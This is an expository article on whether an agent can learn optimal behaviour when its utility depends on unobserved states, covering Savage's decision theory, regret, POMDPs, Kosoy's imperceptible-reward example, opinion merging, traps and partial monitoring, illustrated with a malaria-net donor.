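# Learnability of beliefs when utility depends on unobserved features of the world

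## What learning theory and decision theory each assume

Decision theory and learning theory both study an agent that must act without knowing how the world is. Decision theory is about which option an agent should rationally take, given what it believes and wants. Learning theory is about whether an agent that starts out ignorant can come to act as well as one that knew the facts from the start, and how long that takes. Researchers often use the two together, and in most of their problems the theories don't conflict, because the agent sees how well each of its choices turned out. They conflict when the agent's utility, the number that measures how much it values an outcome, depends on something it does not see.

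Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a donor, Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually cannot see the result when it happens, and may never see it. A donor gets the same receipt whether a malaria net keeps a child alive or lies unused in a warehouse. Decision theory can explain why Alice's gift still makes sense.

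### States, acts and outcomes

The standard framework is that of the statistician Leonard Savage. The "world" is whatever the person is uncertain about, and Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Exactly one state is the true one. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is what the person ends up with, and an act is a function that attaches an outcome to every state. The person also has a prior, which is a probability $P$ for each state, and a utility $u$ for each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the value of an act $f$ as its expected utility:

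$$U(f)=\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i))$$

Suppose the donor can buy a net through a northern or a southern programme, and believes that families use the nets in only one region. She assigns probability 0.6 to that region being the north. A protected child is worth 1 to her, a wasted net 0, and keeping the money 0.3.

| Act | Northern nets get used (0.6) | Southern nets get used (0.4) | Expected utility |
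|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the north | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Give to the south | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Keep the money | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

She should give to the north. The calculation doesn't depend on what she will perceive afterwards, and Savage meant outcomes to be this broad. He says they may involve, among other things, money, health, the "well-being of others" and the will of God. His best-known example also includes an unseen outcome. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If he throws it away without looking, Savage's table gives the outcome as a five-egg omelet and one good egg destroyed if the egg was good, and a five-egg omelet if it was rotten. The cook eats the same breakfast in both cases and never finds out which outcome occurred.

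Savage also proved that the prior and the utilities need not be assumed separately. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The donor reveals her belief in the north by choosing to stake a child's safety there. The axioms constrain how her preferences relate to one another, but they don't require that evidence ever confirm her beliefs.

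Karni (2017) objects to this in *States of nature and the nature of states*, arguing that states must be observable, in the sense that independent observers can agree on what happened. The argument rests on the idea that the bets a person will accept reveal her probabilities, and a bet can't be settled if nobody can establish who won. Karni therefore builds states out of actions and their observable results, and reworks Savage's omelet example. If the egg is thrown away unseen, the only outcome is a five-egg omelet, because no one could perceive the difference between the two outcomes Savage listed. This requirement is weaker than requiring the agent herself to see the outcome. On Karni's account, a bet on the nets would be acceptable if field workers could record the result and the parties accepted their report, even if the donor never read it.

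Time plays little role in Savage's framework. He treats choosing a whole plan as a single decision, so "give to the north, and switch if the newspapers report that the nets are rotting" is one act. A plan can respond to observations, but one that doesn't is still an act with an expected utility.

### Policies, feedback and regret

In learning theory observations are indispensable. The agent faces a long series of steps. At each one it takes an action and receives an observation, and its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history of actions and observations so far. A hypothesis describes, completely or in part, how the world responds to the agent's actions. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses among which the agent must learn. Utility arrives in instalments called rewards, one per step, and in the version that Kosoy uses the agent maximises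 the expected value of

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n$$

where $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ the weights add up to 100, so the agent in effect cares about something like a hundred steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 it has longer to learn, and early mistakes matter less.

The agent's performance is measured by its regret, which is the utility it loses compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. For example, in a two-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Suppose the donor now buys nets one at a time and sends each one north or south, and a field worker then tells her whether the family uses it. Families use 70% of the northern nets and 50% of the southern ones, but she doesn't know these rates. A used net is worth 1 and an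 unused one 0, so each net she sends south adds 0.2 to her expected regret.

A simple policy is to try each programme $m$ times and then stay with whichever did better. The trial phase costs $0.2m$, for the $m$ nets that went south. After it she may still pick the wrong programme through bad luck, but a standard inequality for averages (Hoeffding's) puts the probability of that at no more than $e^{-0.04m}$. Adding the cost of the trials to the expected cost of a wrong choice gives these upper bounds:

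| Nets in all | Trials per programme | Total regret, at most | Regret per net, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 22.9 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 40.6 | 0.0041 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 50.9 | 0.0005 |

Total regret grows far more slowly than the number of nets, so average regret shrinks towards zero. The trial numbers in the table suit a gap of 0.2. If the donor does not know the gap, she can let the number of trials grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of nets, and her average regret will still shrink towards zero. Without the field worker's messages, she would lose just as much in the trial phase and learn nothing from it.

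Regret is relative to a hypothesis, and the donor does not know which hypothesis is true. Bayesian regret gives a single number by averaging regret over her prior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) defines it this way for bandits. In the example, suppose the second hypothesis mirrors the first, with the south at 70% and the north at 50%. The trial policy treats the two programmes alike, so the bounds in the table hold under both hypotheses. They therefore hold for Bayesian regret, whatever her prior over the two.

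*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later overview of her research programme, gives a reason to want more than maximal expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility does well on average across the possible worlds in its prior, but it lives in only one of them, and a good average doesn't guarantee that it does well there. On her account, an agent learns a fact when it comes to behave optimally given that fact. This is the reason for the interest in learnable hypothesis classes. Roughly, a class is learnable if an agent can drive its average regret to zero under every hypothesis in the class.

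Reinforcement learning, the branch of learning theory that deals with agents whose actions change their surroundings, usually assumes by definition that the agent perceives a reward at every step, either through a separate channel or by computing it from what it has observed. This holds even in work on hidden states. In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), the agent doesn't observe the underlying states, but the reward is a function of the observation, and the agent observes the reward when it receives it. *Achieving $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(\sqrt{T})$ Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) likewise attaches a known reward to each observation.

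### Rewards that depend on a hidden state

The POMDP of those titles, short for partially observable Markov decision process, is the natural model for the donor once her messages stop. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it back to work by Åström in 1965. In plain words, the world is always in some condition that the agent does not see. The agent's action changes that condition, and the new condition gives off a signal, which may be more or less informative. In symbols, a POMDP has

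- a set $S$ of hidden states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $O$ of observations;
- transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$, for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- observation probabilities $\Omega(o\mid s',a)$, for receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s)$, which gives the reward in state $s$ (many authors let it depend on the action too).

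A state here is the condition of the world at one moment. Savage's states are broader, since each one specifies which hypothesis is true and everything that happens under it. For the donor, $s$ includes whether the last net protects a child, $a$ is her choice of programme, and $o$ is the receipt.

A reward is perceived if the agent can work it out from its own actions and observations, and unperceived (Kosoy says "imperceptible") if it cannot. The first kind is a special case of the general model, since one can always write the reward into the observation. An agent that knows $T$, $\Omega$ and $R$ can cope with the second kind as well. It keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each hidden state, and after each action and observation revises it by Bayes's rule:

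$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\Omega(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

It can then plan for the highest expected reward, $\sum_s b(s)R(s)$ at each step, without ever seeing a reward.

Learning is harder, but still sometimes possible, when the agent must learn $T$ and $\Omega$ as it goes. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes the reward depend on the hidden state and states that the agent does not know what reward it has received. Its algorithm alternates between exploring, to estimate the unknown probabilities, and exploiting those estimates. Over $n$ steps its regret grows no faster than $n^{2/3}\sqrt{\log n}$, so the average regret per step goes to zero. This result requires that the agent knows which hidden states are good, that the observations carry enough information about the states, and that every state can follow every other whatever the agent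 does. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) makes the task easier in a different way. The states that determine the reward stay hidden while the learner acts, but it sees them afterwards, much as a donor might get an audit at the end of each year.

Decision theory does not guarantee conditions like these. The quantity an agent ought to maximise under decision theory may never appear in the data it has to learn from under learning theory. The donor who puts probability 0.6 on the north and sees only receipts gives to the north every month, and her choice is consistent with Savage's axioms. If in fact only southern families use their nets, she loses a full unit of utility every month, and she will never learn this from the receipts.

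Kosoy reduces the problem to a small POMDP. The agent starts in a neutral state worth ½. From then on, one of its two actions always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. There is only one possible observation, so it carries no information. Two hypotheses differ on which action is the good one. With an even prior and $\gamma=0.99$, every policy has an expected reward of ½ at each step, for a discounted total of 50. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would get ½ at the first step and 1 at each later one, for a discounted total of 99.5. The Bayesian regret is therefore 49.5 for every policy. A longer horizon does not help, since the average loss per step approaches ½ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The agent knows the reward function here, and none of its actions does irreversible damage. The example is harsher than the donor's real situation, since somebody could travel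 to the villages and count nets. Kosoy and Abram Demski, another theorist of agency, disagree about whether an agent can sensibly value something that no experiment would ever reveal.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed, does not remove the difficulty. The agent can compute that value, so the new reward is a perceived one, and Kosoy shows that the replacement leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. It therefore makes no difference for Savage's purposes, but it does change the regret. In the small POMDP, the new reward is ½ at every step, regardless of the actions taken. The informed agent used for comparison now gets 50 as well, so the regret falls from 49.5 to zero although the agent has learned nothing. This happens because the informed agent knows how the true environment produces observations, but must calculate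 its rewards as if it did not know which environment it is in.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds two further objections to the exchange. First, proofs about learning need assumptions about the utility function, and an assumption that is natural for a utility over the world, such as the number of people with malaria, can be quite unnatural for the corresponding expectation over histories of observations. Second, the exchange ties what an agent wants to what it happens to see. Two donors who care about the same children but read different newspapers would have utilities defined over different things, so we couldn't directly say that they want the same outcome.

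## What it means for a belief to be learnable

After a year, the donor who sees only receipts can predict when the next one will arrive and what it will look like, but she still won't know whether to send her money north or south. Whether her belief about the nets is learnable therefore depends on whether learning should produce accurate predictions, good actions, or just a belief of a form that evidence could have shaped. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, instead use "learnability" to mean that an outside analyst can recover a person's preferences from her choices.

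### Accurate predictions

The best-known theorem about prediction comes from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who published it in 1962. Two people start with different priors, watch the same unending stream of data and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Let $Q$ and $P$ be the probabilities they start with for whole streams. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem, their opinions merge if $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, which means that every event with a positive probability under $Q$ also has a positive probability under $P$. Then, with $Q$-probability 1,

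$$\sup_E\,\bigl|P(E\mid h_n)-Q(E\mid h_n)\bigr|\;\to\;0$$

where $h_n$ is the data up to step $n$ and $E$ ranges over all events, including those that concern the entire future. Suppose $Q$ is the true law of the data and $P$ belongs to a forecaster. If she has not ruled out anything that could happen, she ends up forecasting as well as someone who knew the truth.

This condition is easy to meet with a short list of hypotheses. Suppose the field worker is back, and the donor thinks that families use either 70% or 50% of the northern nets, with probability ½ for each. If 70% is right, she gives every event at least half its true probability, so she rules out nothing that can happen. The condition can fail with a continuum of hypotheses. If she spreads her prior evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, she gives probability 0 to a long-run share of exactly 70%, even though that share will occur.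 Blume and Easley (1993), in *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*, point out that the theorem does not cover cases like this one.

Her forecasts about the next net still become accurate. Once she has heard that families use $k$ of the first $n$ nets, she gives the next net a $(k+1)/(n+2)$ chance of being used, and this approaches 0.7. Only her forecasts about the infinite future, such as whether the long-run share is exactly 0.7, never become accurate. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996) consider a weaker kind of merging that covers predictions about the near future and does not need absolute continuity.

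Predicting well is also different from knowing which hypothesis is true. Blume and Easley describe a forecaster who must decide between two hypotheses about a sequence of independent draws. For example, the chance of heads on toss $t$ could be ½ under one hypothesis and $½+1/(t+3)$ under the other. The gap shrinks so quickly that the two forecasts soon nearly agree, and no amount of data will settle which hypothesis is true. In another of their examples, the forecaster learns the truth and still can't predict. A point moves around the unit interval by a fixed rule, which sends $x$ to $2x$ if $x$ is at most ½ and to $2-2x$ otherwise. She doesn't know where the point started, but is told at each step which half of the interval it is in. After $T$ reports she knows the starting position to within about $2^{-T}$. But the rule doubles any small error at every step, so her forecast of which half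 comes next approaches fifty-fifty.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, extended the theory of prediction to games that the same players repeat forever. Each player begins with beliefs about the others' strategies. These beliefs must again be compatible with the truth, meaning that any event with positive probability under the strategies actually in use must have positive probability under each player's beliefs. Bayesian updating then leads to accurate predictions of future play. If the players also know their own payoffs and maximise expected utility, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

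Compatibility is a demanding assumption here because the other players are learning too. If Alice simulates Bob while he simulates her, she enters an infinite loop. For this reason, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* holds that an agent's hypotheses can rarely include the other agent's true behaviour. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games of incomplete information in which players almost never learn to predict each other's behaviour, even approximately. Sandroni (2000) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for convergence to equilibrium, and defends the original assumption of absolute continuity on the grounds that it excludes no observable behaviour that is consistent with Nash equilibrium in the long run. The assumption restricts players' beliefs much more than their observable behaviour.

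Even perfect predictions may not settle which action to take. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for two rival forecasters, showing that either the data discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge. But two donors could both predict the receipts correctly while one is certain that only northern families use their nets and the other is certain that only southern families do. The receipts would discredit neither donor and their forecasts would agree from the first month, yet they would keep sending their money to opposite places.

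### Hypotheses that no observation can separate

Two hypotheses $\mu$ and $\nu$ are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all observations under every policy. Bayes's rule then leaves their relative standing untouched. After any history $h$ that the agent could produce with a policy $\pi$,

$$\frac{P(\mu\mid h)}{P(\nu\mid h)}=\frac{P(\mu)}{P(\nu)}\cdot\frac{\mu^\pi(h)}{\nu^\pi(h)}=\frac{P(\mu)}{P(\nu)}$$

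where $\mu^\pi(h)$ is the probability of $h$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and $\mu$ is true. The last fraction in the middle is always 1. A donor who starts at 0.6 to 0.4 stays at 0.6 to 0.4.

Two hypotheses are truly equivalent only if the agent could not tell them apart under any policy open to her. The donor's two hypotheses give the same receipts as long as she only writes cheques, but she could tell them apart by flying out to look. They are therefore equivalent only under the policy she happens to follow.

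A Bayesian agent may not notice anything wrong in either case. By a result that Blume and Easley trace to the mathematician Joseph Doob, the agent's own prior assigns probability 1 to its beliefs eventually converging, but they may not converge to the truth. They will if the hypotheses are mutually singular, meaning that for any two of them, some set of data streams has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. Usage rates of 70% and 50% meet this condition, since the long-run share of nets in use will distinguish them. Observationally equivalent hypotheses don't meet it, because they assign the same probability to every set of data streams.

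Often the equivalence is harmless. If the donor can never find out which of two factories made a net, and their nets are equally good, she should act the same way under both hypotheses. Not knowing which hypothesis is true can leave her worse off only when the best action depends on it.

### Good actions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore judges learning by whether the agent comes to act optimally. To make this exact, write $V_\mu(\pi,\gamma)$ for the expected discounted utility of policy $\pi$ when hypothesis $\mu$ is true. A hypothesis class $H$ is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that

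$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\Bigl(\max_\pi V_\mu(\pi,\gamma)-V_\mu(\pi_\gamma,\gamma)\Bigr)=0\qquad\text{for every }\mu\in H$$

The large bracket is the regret. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns total regret into average regret. The policy may change with $\gamma$, just as the donor ran more trials when she had more nets to give. The same family of policies must work for every hypothesis in the class, because the agent doesn't know in advance which one is true.

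The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* connects this definition with Bayesian regret, the prior-weighted average of the regrets under each hypothesis. If the class is countable and the prior gives every hypothesis nonzero probability, a family of policies learns the class exactly when its Bayesian regret goes to zero. If Bayesian regret goes to zero, so does the regret under each hypothesis, because none of the regrets is negative. For example, the regret under a hypothesis with prior 0.01 is at most a hundred times the Bayesian regret. Bayes-optimal policies minimise Bayesian regret, so they learn any such class that can be learned.

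The guarantee does not extend to worlds outside the class. In one example from the same essay, the agent knows that one action always lowers its utility and the other never does. Its class contains only bandit hypotheses, under which each observation depends solely on the action just taken. One policy takes the harmful action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently when the pattern breaks. Under any bandit hypothesis, the alternation has at most a ¼ chance of lasting another two steps, so the policy soon switches, its average regret vanishes, and it has therefore learned the class. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the harmful action forever. Absolute continuity had a similar role in the theorems on prediction, which give no guarantee for a forecaster who has ruled out the truth.

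A learnable class can still take a very long time to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a terminal that gives reward only after the agent has typed the correct password. If the password has 20 binary digits, an agent that tries the 1,048,576 possibilities one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or some ten million keystrokes, to learn just 20 bits of information. Wrong attempts do no lasting damage, so as $\gamma$ approaches 1, those keystrokes become a negligible part of the agent's future and average regret goes to zero.

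### One missing bit

In Kosoy's small POMDP a single bit is missing, and no amount of time will supply it. Its states $s_0$ (the neutral start), $s_-$ and $s_+$ have rewards ½, 0 and 1, and the only observation is a blank one. The two hypotheses, $T_+$ and $T_-$, swap the effects of the actions $a_+$ and $a_-$, whichever state the agent is in:

| Action | Next state if $T_+$ is true | Next state if $T_-$ is true |
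|---|---|---|
| $a_+$ | $s_+$ (reward 1) | $s_-$ (reward 0) |
| $a_-$ | $s_-$ (reward 0) | $s_+$ (reward 1) |

If $\gamma=0.9$, the weights of all steps after the first add up to $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$. An informed agent gets $0.5+9=9.5$, while an agent with equal priors expects $0.5+4.5=5$ under every policy. The Bayesian regret is therefore 4.5, and the average regret is $(1-\gamma)\times4.5=0.45$. For a general discount factor $\gamma$, the average regret is $\gamma/2$.

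Choosing a different policy can't help, and the reason does not depend on the prior. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the agent takes $a_+$ at step $n$. Blank observations give it nothing to react to, so $p_n$ is the same under both hypotheses. At the next step the agent loses $1-p_n$ on average if $T_+$ is true and $p_n$ if $T_-$ is true. These losses always add up to 1, and therefore

$$\text{regret under }T_+\;+\;\text{regret under }T_-\;=\;\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n+1}\;=\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

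With $\gamma=0.9$ the sum is 9. A policy can shift the loss from one hypothesis to the other, but its regret will be 4.5 or more under at least one of them.

Now suppose the agent gives $T_+$ a prior of 0.8. It should always take $a_+$, and it expects $0.5+0.8\times9=7.7$, against 9.5 for an informed agent. The Bayesian regret has fallen from 4.5 to 1.8, and with a prior of 0.99 it would be 0.09, but only because the prior changed. If $T_-$ is true, an agent that always takes $a_+$ still loses the full 9, however confident it was. With the 0.8 prior, its average Bayesian regret is 0.18 at $\gamma=0.9$ and approaches 0.2, not zero, as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

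The agent still predicts its observations perfectly, because both hypotheses give the blank observation probability 1 at every step. Their predictions already agree, so all the conditions for merging hold. Kosoy attributes the problem to the reward function, which gives different values to $s_-$ and $s_+$ although there is no observable difference between them. It is as if Alice, the donor from Dominica, cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition made no difference to how the world behaves. In contrast, others can measure how the people she really cares about are doing.

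If the agent could see its reward after the first action, it would know which hypothesis was true. It would lose at most one reward, worth 0.9 after discounting, and then act perfectly. A class can be learnable even if its states are hidden. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that an agent can learn any class of finite-state POMDPs in which it can get from every state to every other, provided its losses depend only on its actions and observations. Apart from the starting state, which the agent leaves after one step, Kosoy's POMDP allows this movement. It fails only the condition on losses, because the agent cannot see its reward.

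### Replacing the hidden reward with an expected one

The obvious repair is to replace the hidden reward $R(s)$, after each history $h$ of actions and observations, with its conditional expectation

$$\bar R(h)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s)\mid h\bigr]$$

where the average is over the hidden states and also over the hypotheses, weighted by the agent's current beliefs.

Every policy keeps the same expected utility, because averaging within each history and then across histories gives the same result as averaging all at once. So the policy that was best before is still best.

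Regret changes, because one must work out the informed agent's utility separately for each hypothesis, and $\bar R$ already has the average over hypotheses built into it. With the 0.8 prior, $\bar R$ is 0.8 after $a_+$ and 0.2 after $a_-$, and it remains so even when $T_-$ is true. The totals for $\gamma=0.9$ are these:

| Reward and agent | If $T_+$ is true (0.8) | If $T_-$ is true (0.2) | Average |
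|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward, agent that always takes $a_+$ | 9.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Hidden reward, informed agent | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected reward, agent that always takes $a_+$ | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Expected reward, informed agent | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The last row is strange because an agent that knows $T_-$ to be true still takes $a_+$, even though it knows that $a_+$ leads to the worthless state at every step. It does so because $a_+$ earns 0.8 under the expected reward. The ignorant agent does the same, so its regret is zero and the class counts as learnable. Under the hidden reward, both agents get 0.5 out of a possible 9.5.

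This is the most damaging of the three objections in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A guarantee of low regret should hold in the agent's actual world, but the conditional expectation averages over that world and others the agent considers possible. Proving that regret vanishes for the expected reward therefore does not prove that it vanishes for the agent's original utility.

The donor's case also illustrates the objection about assumptions on the utility function. Suppose her utility depends on one present fact, whether a child sleeps under a net tonight. The conditional expectation of that utility depends on her prior and on every letter and newspaper report she has read, so two histories that end with the same receipt can have different values. A method that relies on rewards being a simple function of the current state can exploit the original utility but not the converted one, unless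 the prior happens to keep the conversion simple. Finding out whether it does requires a theory that describes both the world and the observations. In the 2019 essay, Kosoy also worries that a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm might need far more computation for the converted reward.

Comparing the converted utilities of the two donors who read different newspapers would require a joint prior over what both of them observe, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that there is no natural one.

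An agent that has settled on its prior can still safely use the conditional expectation to decide what to do next, because the expectation ranks all policies correctly. However, the agent's conditional expectation is not useful for judging whether it has learned anything.

### Traps

Regret can also fail to vanish when the agent fully observes its rewards. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two actions, each of which leads to a state the agent can never leave. In one environment, the first action leads to a good state and the second to a bad one. In the other environment, the destinations are swapped. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls these states Heaven and Hell. The action that leads to Hell is a trap, meaning that the agent cannot undo its bad consequences, so trying it in order to learn is ruinous.

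Suppose the starting state is worth ½, Heaven is worth 1 per step and Hell 0, with equal priors and $\gamma=0.9$. The agent gets 9.5 if it guesses right and 0.5 if it guesses wrong, for an average of 5. The regret is 4.5, the same as in the example with the blank observation, but the agent fails for a different reason. In the trap, it knows after one step which hypothesis is true but can no longer use the knowledge, whereas in the other example it could change its action at any time but never has a reason to.

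| Problem | Does the agent see its reward? | Can it change course? | Least Bayesian regret at $\gamma=0.9$ | Limit of average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's POMDP | No | Yes | 4.5 | ½ |
| Heaven and Hell | Yes | No | 4.5 | ½ |
| Kosoy's POMDP with a visible reward | Yes | Yes | 0.45 | 0 |

An agent with an invisible reward needs an experiment that gives evidence about the reward, which it can run late, but an agent that faces a trap needs information before it acts, for instance from an adviser who already knows where the traps are. More sensors won't help the second agent if they only detect the state it has already entered.

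Learning theorists usually assume that there are no traps, which roughly means that no mistake made within a short time reduces utility too much under any hypothesis in the class. The real world doesn't meet this requirement, because some mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, are often irreversible. Other agents add to the problem because they remember how one has treated them, and a first impression may be impossible to undo.

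One response is to give up on vanishing regret and ask only that the agent be Bayes-optimal. Faced with Heaven and Hell, such an agent takes whichever action its prior favours. Kosoy finds this demand too weak because it guarantees nothing about any particular environment, so a Bayes-optimal agent can still end up in Hell. Kosoy also finds it too strong because of how hard it is to compute. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard once traps are possible, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem is this hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

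The agent's own death involves both an invisible reward and a trap. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stepping in front of the bullets. The step is irreversible, and the robot will never observe whether the person got away. A POMDP can represent this choice with several "dead" states that all produce the same blank observation, in which actions no longer have any effect, and which carry different rewards depending on what happens to the person. A Bayes-optimal robot can then weigh its sacrifice sensibly, but there is no longer any guarantee of learning, because the robot's beliefs about what follows its death must come from somewhere other than its own experience of being dead.

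### Beliefs of the right form

A weaker requirement than vanishing regret is that if an agent's beliefs come from learning, they must at least be the kind of object that learning could produce. Some of their content may come from the prior and remain unchanged, as long as their form allows evidence to influence them.

The donor's 0.6 for the north passes this test. It is the probability of a hypothesis about what happens when she sends a net to a certain place, and the field worker's reports would have revised a belief of this form. Her receipts don't happen to bear on it. Even the agent in Kosoy's POMDP passes, since $T_+$ and $T_-$ are ordinary hypotheses about how the world responds to actions. The agent would learn in one step which is true if it could see the reward.

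A catalogue of every particle in the universe might not be a learnable belief. If it doesn't specify which particles make up the agent, it gives no probabilities for what the agent would see after each possible action, so no observation can count for or against it until someone adds that information. Decision theories also disagree about what form a belief takes, such as a causal diagram or a joint distribution over actions and outcomes. Requiring a particular form can therefore favour one theory over another without giving the agent any probabilities.

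## Repeated decisions with indirect feedback

Many kinds of feedback lie between a report on every net and an uninformative receipt. For example, the donor might read about the villages in a newspaper without learning what became of her own net. Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback after an action need not reveal the agent's loss. For problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, the theory establishes when this feedback is enough to learn what to do, and how fast an agent can learn it.

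### Losses and signals

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) defines a game by two matrices, each with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. The loss matrix $L$ gives the agent's loss, and the feedback matrix $H$ gives the signal it receives. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent chooses an action $i$ while the world produces an outcome $j$. The agent incurs the loss $L_{ij}$ but sees only $H_{ij}$. It knows both matrices from the start, so only the outcomes are unknown to it. If the signals within each row of $H$ are all different, the agent always learns the outcome. If $H=L$, it sees its own loss and the game is a bandit problem.

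Suppose that for each net, families in exactly one region, north or south, would use it. The donor loses nothing if she sends it there and 1 if she sends it to the other region, and the receipt is the same either way. She can also "look" by hiring a courier who finds out which region would use the net, delivers it there and tells her which region it was. She then loses only his fee, $c$.

| Action | Loss if north | Loss if south | Signal if north | Signal if south |
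|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send north | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Send south | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
| Look | $c$ | $c$ | "north" | "south" |

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, study the same game, framed as spam filtering. The filter can label an email "spam" or "not spam", or it can answer "don't know", which incurs a loss but reveals the correct label.

Regret in this theory compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight:

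$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_{I_tJ_t}-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_{iJ_t}$$

where $I_t$ and $J_t$ are the action and the outcome in round $t$. If the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an agent that knew the distribution would also play one action throughout, so this is close to the regret of the earlier examples. All rounds count equally, and a longer horizon $T$ takes the place of a discount factor closer to 1. The minimax regret of a game is the smallest expected regret that any policy can guarantee, whatever the outcomes. If it grows more slowly than $T$, average regret goes to zero and the agent can learn what to do.

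### Which comparisons the signals support

Let $\ell_i$ be the row of losses for action $i$, and let $p$ be a probability distribution over outcomes. The cell of an action is the set of all distributions under which no other action has a lower expected loss:

$$C_i=\{p:\ \ell_i^{\top}p\le \ell_k^{\top}p\ \text{ for every action } k\}$$

In the donor's game, $p$ is the probability that the north would use the net. The expected loss is $1-p$ for sending the net north, $p$ for sending it south, and $c$ for looking.

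| Fee $c$ | Send north is best | Look is best | Send south is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ | $p\ge$ ½ | never | $p\le$ ½ |
| ½ | $p\ge$ ½ | only at $p=$ ½, in a tie | $p\le$ ½ |
| ¼ | $p\ge$ ¾ | ¼ $\le p\le$ ¾ | $p\le$ ¼ |

Two actions are neighbours if their cells have full dimension and share a boundary one dimension lower. With two outcomes, the distributions form a line segment, so neighbouring cells are intervals that meet at a point. Sending north and sending south are neighbours at a fee of ¾ or ½, but not at ¼, where the cell for looking lies between their cells and looking is a neighbour of both.

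The signal matrix $S_i$ of action $i$ has one row for each signal the action can produce, with a 1 under every outcome that produces that signal and a 0 elsewhere. For either way of sending the net, the matrix is the single row $(1,1)$, because both outcomes give the same receipt. For looking, it has the rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The product $S_ip$ gives the probabilities of the signals, which are all the agent can ever learn about $p$ by taking action $i$.

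Two conditions on the differences between rows of losses determine how hard a game is:

- A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours $i$ and $j$, the difference $\ell_i-\ell_j$ is a weighted sum of rows from the signal matrices of all the actions.
- It is locally observable if the same holds when only some of the actions may contribute rows. These are $i$, $j$ and any other action that is also best everywhere on the boundary between their cells.

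The reason for the weighted sums is that they turn frequencies of signals into comparisons of losses. If $\ell_i-\ell_j=\sum_k S_k^{\top}w_k$ for some weights $w_k$, then the expected difference in loss is

$$(\ell_i-\ell_j)^{\top}p=\sum_k w_k^{\top}(S_kp)$$

The agent can estimate every term on the right from its signals. If no such weights exist, $p$ can change in some direction $v$ that affects which of the two actions is better but leaves the probability of every signal unchanged ($S_kv=0$ for every $k$). If $i$ and $j$ are tied, a small step along $v$ makes one of them better, and a small step in the opposite direction makes the other better. The signals have the same probabilities in both cases, so the agent can't learn from them which action is better.

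Bartók and colleagues prove that only four growth rates are possible.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best under every distribution | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | $\sqrt T$ |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | $T$ |

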